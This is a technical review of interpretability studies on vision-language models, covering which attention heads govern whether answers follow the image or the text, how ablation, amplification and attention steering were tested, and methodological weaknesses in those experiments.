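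The claim that vision is the default is less secure. As a check, the researchers also chose heads by keeping the question fixed and switching between the original and recoloured pictures. Zeroing the promoting heads from this second list changed 40.6% of image answers in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and only 1.4% of memorised ones, reversing the imbalance in the main test. The imbalance also reversed in Qwen2.5-VL-7B (9.0% against 0.5%) and LLaVA-NeXT (32.1% against 3.8%), though not in the PaliGemma models. Lietzow and colleagues point out that even 40.6% is well below the 68–96% in their main test. This is a fair point about how robust the image answers are, but the reversal shows that the imbalance depends partly on how the researchers chose the heads.

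*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) also describes some heads that strengthen visual evidence and others that strengthen memorised knowledge. Intervening on these heads shifted answers in both directions, so answers that follow the image do seem to depend partly on particular heads.

Memorised answers depend on MLP layers as well as attention heads. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, zeroing the promoting MLP layers (30–32) changed 74.0% of memorised answers, nearly as many as zeroing the nine heads. In the 7B version, the figure was only 28.8%.

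### Testing only items the model got right

Zhang et al. and Lietzow et al. both block heads on items that the model originally answered correctly. The score on these items can only fall, which exaggerates the harm. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 items correctly, and blocking heads flips one in ten answers at random. This spoils seven correct answers and fixes three wrong ones, so the score falls from 70% to 66% on all 100 items, but from 100% to 90% on the 70 selected items.

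Blocking random heads is a useful baseline because it goes through the same selection. In Zhang and colleagues' test it had almost no effect, so random flips can't explain much of the 60-point drop. A systematic bias is harder to rule out. Blocking heads that always favour the text would make the model fail many items with a text instruction, and could also correct image items that it had got wrong. If the test excludes items the model originally got wrong, it can't detect that improvement, and heads that bias the model towards text will appear to enforce the instruction.

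The selection can also leave very different items on the two sides of a comparison. The five models in Lietzow and colleagues' study named the usual colour of a recoloured object only 17.7–55.7% of the time, but they named the colour in the picture far more reliably. When a model did give the usual colour, its margin may have been so narrow that a small disturbance would change the answer. Answers that matched the picture may have had a much larger margin and survived the same disturbance.

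The study reports no random-head control that could test whether narrow margins explain the effect, but the suppressing heads provide a partial control. In LLaVA-NeXT, zeroing 14 suppressing heads changed 6.2% of memorised answers, compared with 75.0% for the 24 promoting heads, so narrow margins are unlikely to explain the whole effect. They may explain more of it in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where zeroing just six suppressing heads changed 19.2%. Comparing memorised and image answers that started with the same margin would be a better test.

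The easiest solution is to run the edit on every item and report how many answers stayed right, stayed wrong, went from right to wrong, and went from wrong to right. Readers can still use these counts to look only at the items the model got right before the edit.

### What to put in place of a head's output

Removing a head means replacing its output with another value, such as zero. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, argue that zero is arbitrary and can put the model in a state it would never normally reach. They cite earlier work on this problem, including Li and Janson's *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (2024).

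A head's output usually has a part that is the same for every prompt and a part that depends on the prompt. Suppose one head always pushes the model towards one-word answers and also helps a little with counting people. Zeroing the head removes both effects. If the model then starts its reply with "The photograph", a measure based on the first token records a failure, even though the model might still give the right number later in the reply.

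There are three common alternatives:

- **Mean replacement** uses the head's average output over many prompts. It keeps the constant part, so the head in the example would still push for one-word answers.
- **Resampling** uses the head's output from another, randomly chosen prompt. The vector is one that the head really produces, but it brings in that prompt's content, so the experimenter has to repeat the test with several prompts.
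- **Optimal replacement** uses the fixed vector that does the least harm to the model's predictions on average. Any harm that remains is harm that no constant output could have avoided.

In studies of modality following, mean replacement can fail to remove a head's signal if the average covers only prompts with the same instruction. For example, if a head marks the instruction tokens as "text requested", its average output over prompts with a text instruction still contains that signal. The average should come from equal numbers of prompts with each instruction.

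An average can also be an unnatural input. Jiang and colleagues chose zero because mean replacement made the models' text generation unstable. No replacement value is safe in every case, so it makes sense to test at least two. If zeroing 40 heads lowers the score by 60 points and mean replacement lowers it by 50, the model needs what those heads compute for the particular prompt. If mean replacement lowers it by only 10, most of the drop from zeroing came from losing a constant signal.

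### Removing only what a head reads from the image

Kim and colleagues use a narrower edit. They leave the head in place and replace only the keys and values that it reads from the image, using averages over 100 other photographs:

$$K_{\text{img}} \leftarrow \bar{K}_{\text{img}}, \qquad V_{\text{img}} \leftarrow \bar{V}_{\text{img}}$$

The head then recomputes its attention weights and output. It still receives the text as usual, along with something that resembles an image but contains no information about this particular photograph.

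On the bench question, suppose a head at an instruction token puts 70% of its attention weight on the photograph and 30% on the caption and instruction. Zeroing the head's output removes the contributions of both the image and the text, while replacing the image's keys and values removes the photograph's contribution and leaves most of the text's.

The obvious next step for a study of conflicts would be to make the same edit to the caption's keys and values. If a head helps the model follow the text by fetching the caption's answer, this edit should do as much harm as zeroing the head. If the edit does little harm and zeroing does a lot, the head probably matters because of something it reads elsewhere, such as the words that name the source. None of the blocking experiments on modality conflict described here includes this comparison. Heads in Qwen2.5-VL share keys and values, so the experimenter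 has to give the chosen head its own copy before editing it.

Kim and colleagues studied a simpler task, naming the main object in a photograph, with no conflicting text. They also tested which text tokens receive the image's information. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, almost all of it went to the words that open the assistant's turn, and very little to the question. Keeping the route to three of those opening tokens preserved 97.7% of the score the answer had when only the most important heads were active.

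Zhang and colleagues found that the instruction tokens are central, but their prompts name a source and contain a conflict, so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other. Together, the results mean that zeroing heads only at the instruction tokens could miss an important route in some models. It would be easy to repeat the experiment with the final prompt tokens included.

### Heads that make up for a missing one

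A model may not need a head that it normally uses, because other heads can do the same job. Kim and colleagues cite two studies of this self-repair in language models, McGrath and colleagues' *The Hydra Effect* (2023) and Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), and suspect that it also affected their own results. When they removed image information from one head at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B, in 80% of cases no head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's score.

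This redundancy varies between models. Lietzow and colleagues compared blocking single heads with blocking the whole promoting group. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, blocking the strongest single head changed 9.4% of memorised answers, and 85.5% of the answers that changed when they blocked the group did not change when they blocked any one head. In PaliGemma 3B, blocking one head in layer 15 changed 58.7% of answers. A researcher who tested only single heads would find a clearly responsible head in PaliGemma but might conclude that Qwen has none.

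Repair explains only part of this. If ten heads each add 0.5 to an answer's margin of 3, removing one won't change the answer but removing all ten can flip it, even if no head reacts to the loss of another. Lietzow and colleagues found that blocking a single head still lowered the memorised answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, so each head contributes, but too little to flip most answers. Measuring the answer margin as well as the flips would distinguish this case from true repair, in which the margin hardly changes.

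Some apparent repair occurs because the model rescales the residual vector to a standard size before scoring the possible answers. If "two" leads by 6 in a vector of length 20, the rescaled lead is 6/20 = 0.30. If blocking a head takes 1 off the lead and 2 off the length, the rescaled lead falls to 5/18 = 0.28. The head supplied a sixth of the original lead, but removing it lowers the rescaled lead by only 7%.

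For a head that writes at the last token, a researcher can measure how much the model compensates for losing it. If the head directly adds 0.7 to the final margin but zeroing it lowers the margin by only 0.2, later components and rescaling have restored the other 0.5. Repeating the test with all later components frozen at their normal outputs shows how much of that 0.5 comes from those components rather than from rescaling.

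Blocking heads in groups reduces the problem, because the group may include the backups. Kim and colleagues take this further by editing a random 75% of the model's heads at once. They repeat this 10,000 times for each image and fit a linear regression that predicts the answer's score from which heads were left unedited. A head's coefficient estimates its contribution across many combinations of the others. The regression explained more than 77% of the variance on average in each of the ten models tested. The method requires a lot of compute, about 0.8 GPU hours per image for LLaVA-1.5-7B, or 160 GPU hours for 200 images.

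They then used the coefficients to find how many heads are enough to restore 80% of the answer's score when all others are blocked, and how many they have to block to bring it below 20%. The second number was much larger, and the gap grew with model size. A small set of heads can therefore be enough for a task even if the model can also do the task without them.

This could explain why blocking the five shared heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B had almost no effect. A direct check would be to block those five and recalculate the attribution scores of all the other heads. If some scores rise sharply, those heads are compensating, and blocking them together with the shared five should lower the MFR by more than the sum of the effects of blocking each group alone. If the scores stay the same, the five heads were never important enough to change many answers, despite their high rank.

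## Turning heads up to test whether they can restore the right source

Blocking experiments start with correct answers and try to break them, while amplification experiments start with wrong answers and try to fix them. In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang and colleagues take items on which the model did not follow the instruction, so its MFR on them is 0%. They multiply the outputs of the top-ranked heads by a factor $\alpha$ at every instruction token, and then raise the factor step by step:

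$$\text{Head}_i^{l,j} \leftarrow \alpha \, \text{Head}_i^{l,j}, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

A factor of 10 adds nine extra copies of the vector the head produces for that item. Unlike activation patching, the edit uses nothing from another prompt. If the bench question is about the photograph and amplification changes the answer from "three" to "two", the model must already have had the information to answer correctly.

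### How many failures the edit fixes

Amplifying the 30 top-ranked heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised the MFR from 0% to nearly 60%, both when the instruction named the image and when it named the text. Amplifying the same number of random heads raised it far less. (In the first version of the paper, the amplified heads are the same 5% that were blocked, which would be 40 heads.)

This test has one advantage over the blocking test because it used different items to choose the heads and to test them. Zhang and colleagues ranked the heads on items where the model followed the instruction, then amplified them on items where it didn't.

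The random-head control is weaker here than it was for blocking. Blocking a head removes one copy of its output, but multiplying the output by 10 adds nine copies, so any difference in output size between the selected and random heads also grows ninefold. If the selected heads write vectors of length 3 and the random heads write vectors of length 1, a factor of 10 adds a vector of length 27 for each selected head but only 9 for each random head. A random head would need a factor of 28 to add as much as a selected head. A good control would choose the random heads' factor so that both groups add vectors of the same length.

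Amplifying only the five heads shared by the text and image lists had no significant effect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the shared heads have to work together with specialised ones. But amplifying five heads by a factor of 10 adds only 45 extra copies of a head's output, compared with 270 for 30 heads. Five heads would need a factor of 55 to add as many. As in the blocking test, the fair comparison would be with five specialised heads.

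### Why the MFR levels off

As the factor rises, the MFR increases and then plateaus. Zhang and colleagues attribute the plateau to a threshold effect, in which strengthening the signal changes little once it is strong enough to settle the choice.

That explains why an item stays fixed after the model starts answering it correctly, but not why around 40% of the items never recover. A rough calculation suggests one reason. Let $\Delta(1)$ be the answer margin in the unedited model, which is negative for a failed item, and let $c$ be the amount that the chosen heads together contribute to it. If the effects simply add up, the margin at factor $\alpha$ is

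$$\Delta(\alpha) \approx \Delta(1) + (\alpha - 1)\,c$$

With a margin of −2 and a contribution of 0.5, the answer changes once the factor passes 5. With a contribution of 0.1, the factor has to pass 21. If the contribution is negative, because the heads push the model towards the wrong answer on that item, amplifying them at any strength lowers the margin further.

On this account, the items that recover are those where the heads already pushed the model toward the correct answer, but too weakly to determine its output. Researchers could check this by using the attribution method to calculate $c$ for every failed item before the edit, then testing whether $c$ predicts which items recover and at what factor.

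A flat average could also hide changes in both directions. Raising the factor from 6 to 8 might fix another 5% of the items and undo the fix for a different 5%. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AMPS*, criticise earlier steering methods for applying the same strength throughout, since the effect of a given strength varies substantially. They report that strong steering can impair normal inference and increase errors, while weak steering often does nothing. Recording which factors work for each item would show how many more items could be fixed by choosing the factor for each one separately.

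### When the factor is too high

Zhang and colleagues also tested factors from 8 to 18. At around 10, the MFR was 49.7% for text instructions and 51.0% for image instructions, and at 18 it was close to zero. If these figures come from the same heads as the main result of nearly 60%, performance was already declining at 10.

A simplified example shows how such factors can damage the model. Suppose the chosen heads together add a vector of length 4 to an instruction token, and everything else at that position forms a vector of length 20 at a right angle to it. Later layers rescale the sum to a standard size before using it, so increasing the heads' contribution shrinks the contribution of everything else.

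| Factor | Length of the heads' part | Length of the rest | Rest as a share of the total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20 | 98% |
| 10 | 40 | 20 | 45% |
| 18 | 72 | 20 | 27% |

At a factor of 18, later layers receive the rest of the information, which could include the question or how the model should format its reply, at about a quarter of its usual strength. In the example, raising the factor from 10 to 18 increases the heads' part only from 89% to 96% of the total length after rescaling, which suggests another reason for a plateau.

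The researchers say that amplifying the heads too much destabilises the choice between sources. The MFR can't confirm this, since it was also zero before the edit. An MFR near zero at a factor of 18 could mean that the model writes nonsense, or that it again writes fluent answers from the wrong source. Reporting the share of answers that match neither source would show which.

### Captions with misleading text

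Zhang and colleagues also amplified heads in the Flickr30k captioning task with misleading text. They scored the captions against human-written ones using METEOR and SPICE as well as CIDEr. METEOR matches words and their variants, and SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations that the captions mention.

| Heads amplified | METEOR | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 18.6 | 13.5 |
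| 10 random | 19.8 | 18.6 | 13.6 |
| 20 random | 19.8 | 18.7 | 13.5 |
| 30 random | 19.7 | 18.8 | 13.3 |
| Top 10 | 18.4 | 19.9 | 13.3 |
| Top 20 | 21.1 | 24.3 | 13.5 |
| Top 30 | 20.3 | 23.5 | 13.8 |

Amplifying the top 20 heads raised CIDEr by 5.7 points, or 31%, while amplifying random heads hardly changed it, so the edit affects whole captions as well as one-word answers. But SPICE, which most directly measures what a caption says about the picture, stayed between 13.3 and 13.8. SPICE can change substantially, since it fell to 0.6 when the researchers stopped the instruction tokens from attending to the image. Amplification may have made the captions closer to human-written ones in wording or length without making the model describe the photograph more accurately.

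Amplifying more heads didn't always improve the scores. CIDEr was slightly lower with 30 heads than with 20, and amplifying ten heads lowered METEOR by 1.6 points. Zhang and colleagues say only that their findings may extend to longer outputs, and that caution seems right. Counting how many captions repeat a false detail from the misleading text would be a more direct test. Captioning the same photographs without that text would also show how much of the lost score the edit recovers.

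### What "sufficient" means

The first version of *Instruction Anchor* says that the two interventions establish the heads' "causal necessity and sufficiency". For amplification, sufficiency can only mean that strengthening these heads' output is often enough to change the answer while the rest of the model works normally. The vision encoder still has to process the photograph, earlier heads have to bring its content to the instruction tokens, and later components have to turn the result into a word. Even in this sense, the heads are not sufficient for the roughly 40% of failed items that amplification doesn't recover.

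*Beyond Modality Preference* uses the word similarly when it examines whether redirecting the attention of selected heads is "sufficient to steer" the model, although it changes the heads' attention scores, not their outputs. Kim and colleagues test a stronger kind of sufficiency by blocking all the other heads and measuring how much of the answer's score remains.

A similar test for modality following would replace the outputs of all deep heads except the 30 with their averages at the instruction tokens. If the model still followed the instruction on most items, the 30 heads could make the choice without the other heads in those layers. If the MFR fell to 50%, the 30 heads could influence the choice but not make it alone.

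Even if turning up the top 30 heads fixes the errors, other heads might fix them too. The heads ranked 31 to 60 might fix nearly as many at a slightly higher factor. Comparing the top 30 with random heads is a weaker test, because most random heads probably have little to do with the answer. Testing several consecutive groups from the ranking would show whether the effect drops sharply after the top 30 or declines gradually. If it declines gradually, the "small set of heads" is small partly because of where the researchers set the cutoff.

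### Items the model already gets right

The test starts at an MFR of 0%, so the MFR can't fall, just as it couldn't rise in the blocking test. Random heads go through the same selection and had little effect, so chance flips can't explain a gain of nearly 60 points. But the gain could still come from heads that favour the image whatever the instruction says. Such heads would fix many failures under an image instruction, and the test wouldn't show the damage they do when the user asks about the text.

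Neither of Zhang and colleagues' two tests shows what amplification does to items that the model already answers correctly. That missing figure determines whether the edit improves the model overall. If the model follows the instruction on a share $a$ of all items, and the edit fixes a share $r$ of the failures and breaks a share $b$ of the successes, then

$$\text{MFR}_{\text{new}} = a(1-b) + (1-a)\,r$$

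Suppose the model starts with 70 correct answers out of 100 and the edit fixes 60% of the failures, which adds 18. If the edit also breaks 10% of the successes, the model loses 7 and ends with 81. If it breaks 30%, the model loses 21 and ends with 67, which is worse than before. The gains and losses cancel out when the edit breaks about 26% of the successes. This break-even rate is lower for more accurate models, at just under 7% for one that starts with 90 correct answers.

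Amplifying a head can do a lot of harm. When Hua and colleagues amplified one image promotion head, performance fell far more on questions about the caption than it rose on questions about the image.

A full test would therefore include every item and also amplify the heads on the image list under the text instruction. If the answers then shift towards the image, the list contains promotion heads, which can still be useful if the experimenter knows which source the user wants.

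### Whether a weak signal caused the failure

Turning up these heads can make the model follow the right source even when something else caused the failure, so a successful restoration doesn't show that the heads were too weak.

Suppose when the model succeeds on a question like the one about the bench, it scores "two" at 13 and "three" at 11. In one failure the scores are 10 and 11, because the signal from the photograph is weak. In another they are 13 and 14, because the signal from the caption is unusually strong. Amplification that adds 3 to "two" would fix both failures, although only the first came from a weak photograph signal.

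Researchers can also correct errors from the opposite side, as Jiang and colleagues did when they removed driving heads without strengthening the resisting ones.

To find the cause, researchers need to measure the heads before editing them. If weak heads cause the failures, they should contribute less to the margin on failed items than on successful ones of similar difficulty. The revised version of *Instruction Anchor* makes part of this comparison by plotting the contributions of attention and MLPs in each layer for both kinds of item. Its maps of individual heads cover only the successes, so they can't show whether the 30 heads were unusually weak in the failures.

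Before adjusting attention, *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) measured how much each source contributes to the attention outputs, averaged over all layers and heads. English text contributed more than images in LLaVA-NeXT, and more than Chinese text in Llama-3. Increasing attention to the source with the smaller contribution made the models better at detecting conflicts.

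This is better evidence that the signal was weak than a fix alone would be, but it is about detecting a conflict, not choosing the source that the user named. The researchers also improved detection by increasing attention to the later passage when both passages came from the same modality. They don't claim that equal contributions from the two sources would work best.

### Leaving the other heads alone

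Turning helpful heads up and turning harmful heads down may both fix errors, so an experimenter can use either method or combine them. Some researchers who work on reducing hallucinations in multimodal reasoning models argue for amplifying the helpful heads and leaving the rest alone.

Let $u_h$ be how far head $h$ moves the model in the direction that helps with the task, and let $\gamma_h$ be the factor applied to it, with 1 meaning no change. The total effect of an edit is then approximately

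$$\text{change} \approx \sum_h (\gamma_h - 1)\,u_h$$

Suppose the useful heads have a combined $u$ of 2 and the others a combined $u$ of 1. Multiplying the useful heads by 1.3 gives a change of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Also multiplying the others by 0.8 reduces the total change to 0.6 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, because those heads help a little too.

The argument holds only if the heads an experimenter would turn down are, on average, harmless or slightly helpful. That is plausible for heads whose effects are unknown, but it's a poor assumption for the driving heads of Jiang and colleagues. If the other heads in the example had a combined $u$ of −3, turning them down would add 0.6 and double the benefit. So the argument is a good reason not to turn down heads with unknown effects, but it doesn't apply to heads that an experiment has shown to be harmful.

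The researchers also say amplification is guaranteed to help, which is true only if they have identified the useful heads correctly. They choose heads by depth and by the share of each head's attention that goes to the image, but attention alone doesn't show that a head helps.

The formula also assumes that effects add linearly and ignores the rescaling between layers, so it predicts that a higher factor is always better. The collapse at a factor of 18 shows that this prediction fails for strong edits. The researchers use factors of only 1.16 to 1.40, applied at every token, so the approximation may be reasonable for their method. It offers little support for factors of 8 or 10, even when the edit is limited to the instruction tokens.

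## Using the heads to control a model at inference time

In the amplification experiments, the researchers already knew that the model had answered from the wrong source. Someone deploying a model doesn't know when this has happened. They may know which source to trust more, such as a medical scan over the accompanying notes, but they have to apply the same edit to every input, including those the model would have answered correctly without it.

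### Shifting what 30 heads read

Pan and colleagues, in *Beyond Modality Preference*, change where heads look instead of rescaling what they write. They take the 30 heads with the highest patching scores and add an offset to each head's attention scores before the softmax:

$$\tilde{a}_{ij} = a_{ij} + \alpha\,\hat{c}\,s_j$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the head's attention score from position $i$ to position $j$. The sign $s_j$ is +1 if token $j$ belongs to the target modality, −1 if it belongs to the competing one, and 0 for all other tokens, such as those in the question and the model's output so far. The strength $\alpha$ is the same for all heads, and $\hat{c}$ is the head's patching score divided by the highest patching score in the group. The edit applies at every position, both while the model processes the prompt and while it generates output.

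Suppose a head gives 0.20 of its attention to the photograph of the bench, 0.30 to the caption and 0.50 to other tokens. An offset of 1 in favour of the photograph multiplies the first share by e (about 2.72) and divides the second by e, which gives 0.54, 0.11 and 0.50. Rescaled to sum to one, the shares are about 0.47, 0.10 and 0.43. The photograph now gets the largest share of the head's attention, but the caption still gets some.

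The main experiments use a strength of 30, which changes the top head's ratio of image attention to text attention by a factor of $e^{60}$, or about $10^{26}$. Even a head with a tenth of the top score gets an offset of 3, which would turn the shares above into 0.89, 0.003 and 0.11. Steering this strongly is close to masking the caption, and the effect on answers does level off at moderate strengths.

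The edit changes the top heads more than masking would. Masking only the caption would leave the head in the example with 0.29 of its attention on the photograph and 0.71 on the other tokens. With an offset of 30, the photograph also outweighs the question by a factor of $e^{30}$, so almost all of the head's attention goes to the photograph. The model can still use the caption because the other 1,122 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B work as usual.

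### Results against a prompt and a steering vector

Pan and colleagues compare the edit with two other ways to make a model favour one source. The first adds a sentence to the prompt, such as "Answer the question based on the image." The second is a steering vector from the researchers who built MC². To compute it, Pan and colleagues ran the model on 500 MC² items, once with an instruction to follow the text and once with an instruction to follow the image, and averaged the difference between its internal vectors at one layer. Adding this difference at every token pushes answers towards the text, and subtracting it pushes them towards the image.

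The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MC², as percentages of all items.

| Method | Target: image, image answers | Target: image, text answers | Target: text, image answers | Target: text, text answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt sentence | 61.10 | 28.45 | 24.90 | 64.60 |
| Steering vector | 59.95 | 27.60 | 27.35 | 61.05 |
| 30 heads | 79.50 | 5.25 | 1.25 | 86.75 |

Without any of these methods, the model gives the image's answer on 47.25% of items and the text's on 42.20%. Steering 30 heads therefore adds 32 points in one direction and 45 in the other, two to three times the gain from the prompt sentence.

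Steering the same heads also worked on the conflict datasets that were not used to select them. The clearest case is LLaVA-OneVision-7B on MMCD. When the prompt asked for the text's answer, the model gave it only 14.41% of the time, and steering the heads raised that to 100%.

The comparison with the steering vector is less clear because the vector's effect depends heavily on its scale. Pan and colleagues used a quarter of the standard scale for Qwen3-VL-8B on these datasets to keep its answers stable, but the full scale for the other three models. At full scale, the vector sometimes pushed answers the wrong way. On CorrelationQA, steering Qwen2.5-VL-7B towards the text with the vector lowered its share of text answers from 46.73% to 27.42%, while steering the heads raised it to 52.60%. Choosing the vector's scale separately for each model might close some of the gap.

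The prompt was also short. The instructions used to build the vector are more explicit and tell the model what to do if the text and image are inconsistent. It would have been easy to test those as prompts too.

The gains were much smaller on PhD, a set of questions about pictures that come with misleading text. On the subset with directly conflicting text, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 64.4% of questions correctly from the image, and steering its heads towards the image raised this to 70.2%. Two methods that require no knowledge of the model's heads did nearly as well. Asking the model to reason step by step gave 69.1%, and visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which favours words the model gives a higher probability with the real image than with a distorted copy, gave 69.6%.

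### What the controls say about location

The choice of heads matters. Steering the selected heads gave more image answers (79.50%) than steering random heads (47.50%) or random heads from the same layers (54.75%). But steering all the heads did almost as well (77.10%). In the text direction, steering all the heads and steering only the selected 30 gave almost identical results (86.70% and 86.75%).

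Successful steering alone doesn't show which heads normally determine whether a model follows the image or the text. Redirecting every head towards the photograph moves the answer that way, whichever heads normally make the difference. The evidence that the selected 30 heads matter comes from the weak results of steering other groups of 30. The most useful additional experiment would be to steer every head except the selected 30. If image answers stayed near 47%, this kind of control would require the selected heads. If they reached 75%, many other heads could together produce the same effect.

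The weights make these controls harder to interpret. The all-heads test can't have given every head an offset of 30, because then no head could have attended to the question, and the model could hardly have answered 77% of the items correctly. The test probably kept the weights $\hat{c}$, which give low-ranked heads little or no offset. If so, "all heads" mostly means the selected heads plus many weakly edited ones, which makes the matching results less surprising.

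The same rule could weaken the other controls. Dividing by the highest score in a random group gives the highest-scoring head full strength, but the rest may get very little. If the 30 lowest-ranked heads scored exactly zero, they would not be edited. Steering those heads in either direction gave image answers on 47.20% of items, almost the same as the unedited rate. A fairer control would give the comparison heads the same 30 weights as the selected ones.

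Pan and colleagues also tried adding the offset to the target's tokens without subtracting it from the competitor's, which gave 79.25% instead of 79.50%. They conclude that increasing attention to the trusted source accounts for most of the effect. However, at a strength of 30, a top head gives almost all its attention to the target with or without the subtraction, because a softmax depends only on differences between scores. Repeating the comparison at a strength of 1 or 2 would be more informative.

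### Removing the untrusted source

If the user already knows which source to trust, deleting the other one is simpler than steering the heads. The next table compares the two approaches on MC² by the percentage of items on which the model gave the trusted source's answer.

| Model | Image alone | Steered to image | Text alone | Steered to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 85.40 | 79.50 | 87.85 | 86.75 |
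| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.35 | 59.80 | 87.30 | 80.60 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 86.80 | 60.95 | 87.05 | 84.50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 82.50 | 51.70 | 85.80 | 86.00 |

Deleting the text beats steering towards the image in every model, by about 6 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and by 25 to 31 points in the others. Steering towards the text comes much closer to using the text alone.

When steered towards the image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still gives the text's answer on 15.95% of items. Assuming that no answer counts for both sources, about 24% match neither, twice the unedited rate of 12%. Some of those answers may be vague or wrong because the edit disturbed the model. Others may be compromises between the image and the text, because 30 heads now attend almost exclusively to the photograph while the other 754 still attend to the text.

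Pan and colleagues acknowledge that when the trusted source is known in advance, using only that source may be a strong baseline. They defend steering with two arguments, one about inputs that agree and one about inputs that only partly conflict.

When the sources agree, deleting one throws away useful information. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite the MC² texts so that they supported the image's answer. Qwen3-VL-8B then answered 94.50% of the questions correctly with both sources, compared with 85.40% from the image alone. If a share $p$ of the inputs conflict and the user trusts the image, the unedited model scores $94.50 - 47.25p$ with both sources, while the image alone always scores 85.40. The two are equal at $p \approx 0.19$, so keeping both sources and leaving the model unedited is better than always deleting the text if fewer than about one input in five conflicts.

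In a partial conflict, the correct answer needs information from both sources. The caption of the bench photograph might give the wrong number of people but correctly name the woman on the left. To answer "What is the name of the person on the left?", a model has to find her position in the photograph and her name in the caption. Deleting the caption would remove the name, but a steered model could still get it through its unedited heads. This is the best argument for steering, but the researchers say their evaluation contains no such cases and leave them to future work.

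### Steering only when the sources disagree

To avoid editing inputs that agree, Pan and colleagues also built an adaptive version. It runs the model on the image alone and on the text alone, then compares the scores that the two runs give to possible next tokens. It uses every token that is in the top 50 of either run and computes the cosine similarity $s$ between the two lists of scores. A low similarity suggests a conflict. The steering strength is then

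$$\alpha = \alpha_{\max}\,\sigma\left(\frac{\tau - s}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The maximum strength $\alpha_{\max}$ is 50, the threshold $\tau$ is 0.801, and $\lambda$, which sets how sharply the strength changes near the threshold, is 0.05.

The adaptive version weakens steering on inputs that agree but never switches it off. A similarity of 0.70 gives a strength of about 44. A similarity of 0.90, which indicates clear agreement, still gives a strength of about 6, enough to change the top head's ratio of image to text attention by a factor of $e^{12}$, or more than 100,000. Even two identical lists give a strength of 0.9, close to the offset of 1 in the worked example.

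As a yes-or-no detector, the threshold correctly identified 83.0% of conflicting inputs and 74.0% of agreeing ones. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold using the same 200 pairs. Repeating the procedure with a different random sample gave 79% and 72%.

False alarms matter most when conflicts are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs conflict. At the first pair of rates, the detector flags 83 of them and 234 of the 900 that agree, so only about a quarter of the flagged inputs conflict. False alarms probably do little harm, since both sources support the same answer, and the adaptive version kept most of the benefit of having two sources when conflicts were rare.

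The larger problem is that the detector has already run the model on the trusted source alone, so when it finds a conflict, the user could take that run's answer. If the detector's errors are unrelated to the model's, a system that did this in Qwen3-VL-8B would give the image's answer on 0.83 × 85.40% + 0.17 × 47.25% = 79% of conflicts. Steering at a strength of 30 instead would give 74%. Again, steering could do better on partial conflicts.

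Pan and colleagues suggest looking for a conflict signal that doesn't need separate runs. Such a signal probably exists, since Nguyen and colleagues detected conflicts from a single internal vector in LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

### Suppressing driving heads when a probe finds a conflict

Jiang and colleagues use such a signal in their method, MACI (Modality-conflict-Aware Causal Intervention). MACI zeroes a model's driving heads, which push the model towards a false premise, but only on questions that a probe classifies as conflicts.

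While the model processes the prompt, the probe averages the outputs of the 40 strongest resisting heads at the last token into one vector. A logistic regression turns this average into a probability of conflict, and if the probability exceeds a threshold, the method sets the driving heads to zero. The driving heads also carry a usable signal, but the probe reads only the resisting heads, so the method never edits the heads it uses for detection.

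The probe had an AUC between 0.89 and 0.95 on false premises about objects. Without further training, it also worked on false premises about attributes, with AUCs from 0.77 in LLaVA-7B to 0.89 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The probe needs labelled examples of conflicts for training, unlike the detector based on single-source runs.

The table shows how MACI affects answers to questions with false premises about objects and to neutral versions of the same questions. A language model judged whether each answer followed the premise and whether it was accurate. The last column shows accuracy as measured by a different judge.

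| Model | Followed the false premise (%) | Accuracy on neutral questions, judged by DeepSeek-V3.2 (%) | Same accuracy, judged by Llama-3.3-70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8 → 24.1 | 78.2 → 77.7 | 75.0 → 75.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5 → 26.4 | 74.7 → 74.6 | 72.4 → 70.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0 → 46.8 | 73.5 → 68.8 | 71.6 → 68.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4 → 26.2 | 71.9 → 70.0 | 68.1 → 65.1 |
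| LLaVA-7B | 86.4 → 67.6 | 63.4 → 56.9 | 62.1 → 60.6 |

In all five models, MACI reduced hallucinations more than any of the four decoding methods in the comparison. Some of those methods also lowered accuracy on neutral questions more than MACI did. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, VCD lowered the hallucination rate to 25.1%, close to MACI's result, but cut accuracy on neutral questions by nine points.

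The size of the side effects depends on the judge. Jiang and colleagues report that accuracy stayed within two points of normal in the two Qwen models and LLaVA-NeXT. With Llama as the judge, only one of those three models stays within two points, although the loss in LLaVA-7B shrinks from 6.5 points to 1.5.

Whether MACI is worth using depends on how common false premises are. In InternVL3-8B, MACI prevents 22 hallucinations per 100 misleading questions and loses about 5 correct answers per 100 neutral ones. If one prevented hallucination is worth one lost answer, MACI helps overall only when more than about 17% of questions have a false premise. The true threshold may be higher, because an answer that avoids the false premise can still be wrong.

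Using the probe to decide when to remove the driving heads is also less effective than removing them on every question. On object premises, MACI achieves about 86% of the reduction from unconditional removal, averaged over the five models. On SCI-SemanticConflict, where neither the heads nor the probe had any further training, MACI lowers the rate by 7.9 points on average, compared with 12.4 for unconditional removal. The probe presumably misses more conflicts in questions unlike those it was trained on.

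MACI always protects the image, so it can't help a user who trusts the text. Zeroing the promoting heads that Lietzow and colleagues describe has a similar limit, because it mainly moves answers towards the image. Shifting attention scores can move answers towards either the image or the text, because the experimenter chooses the sign of the shift.

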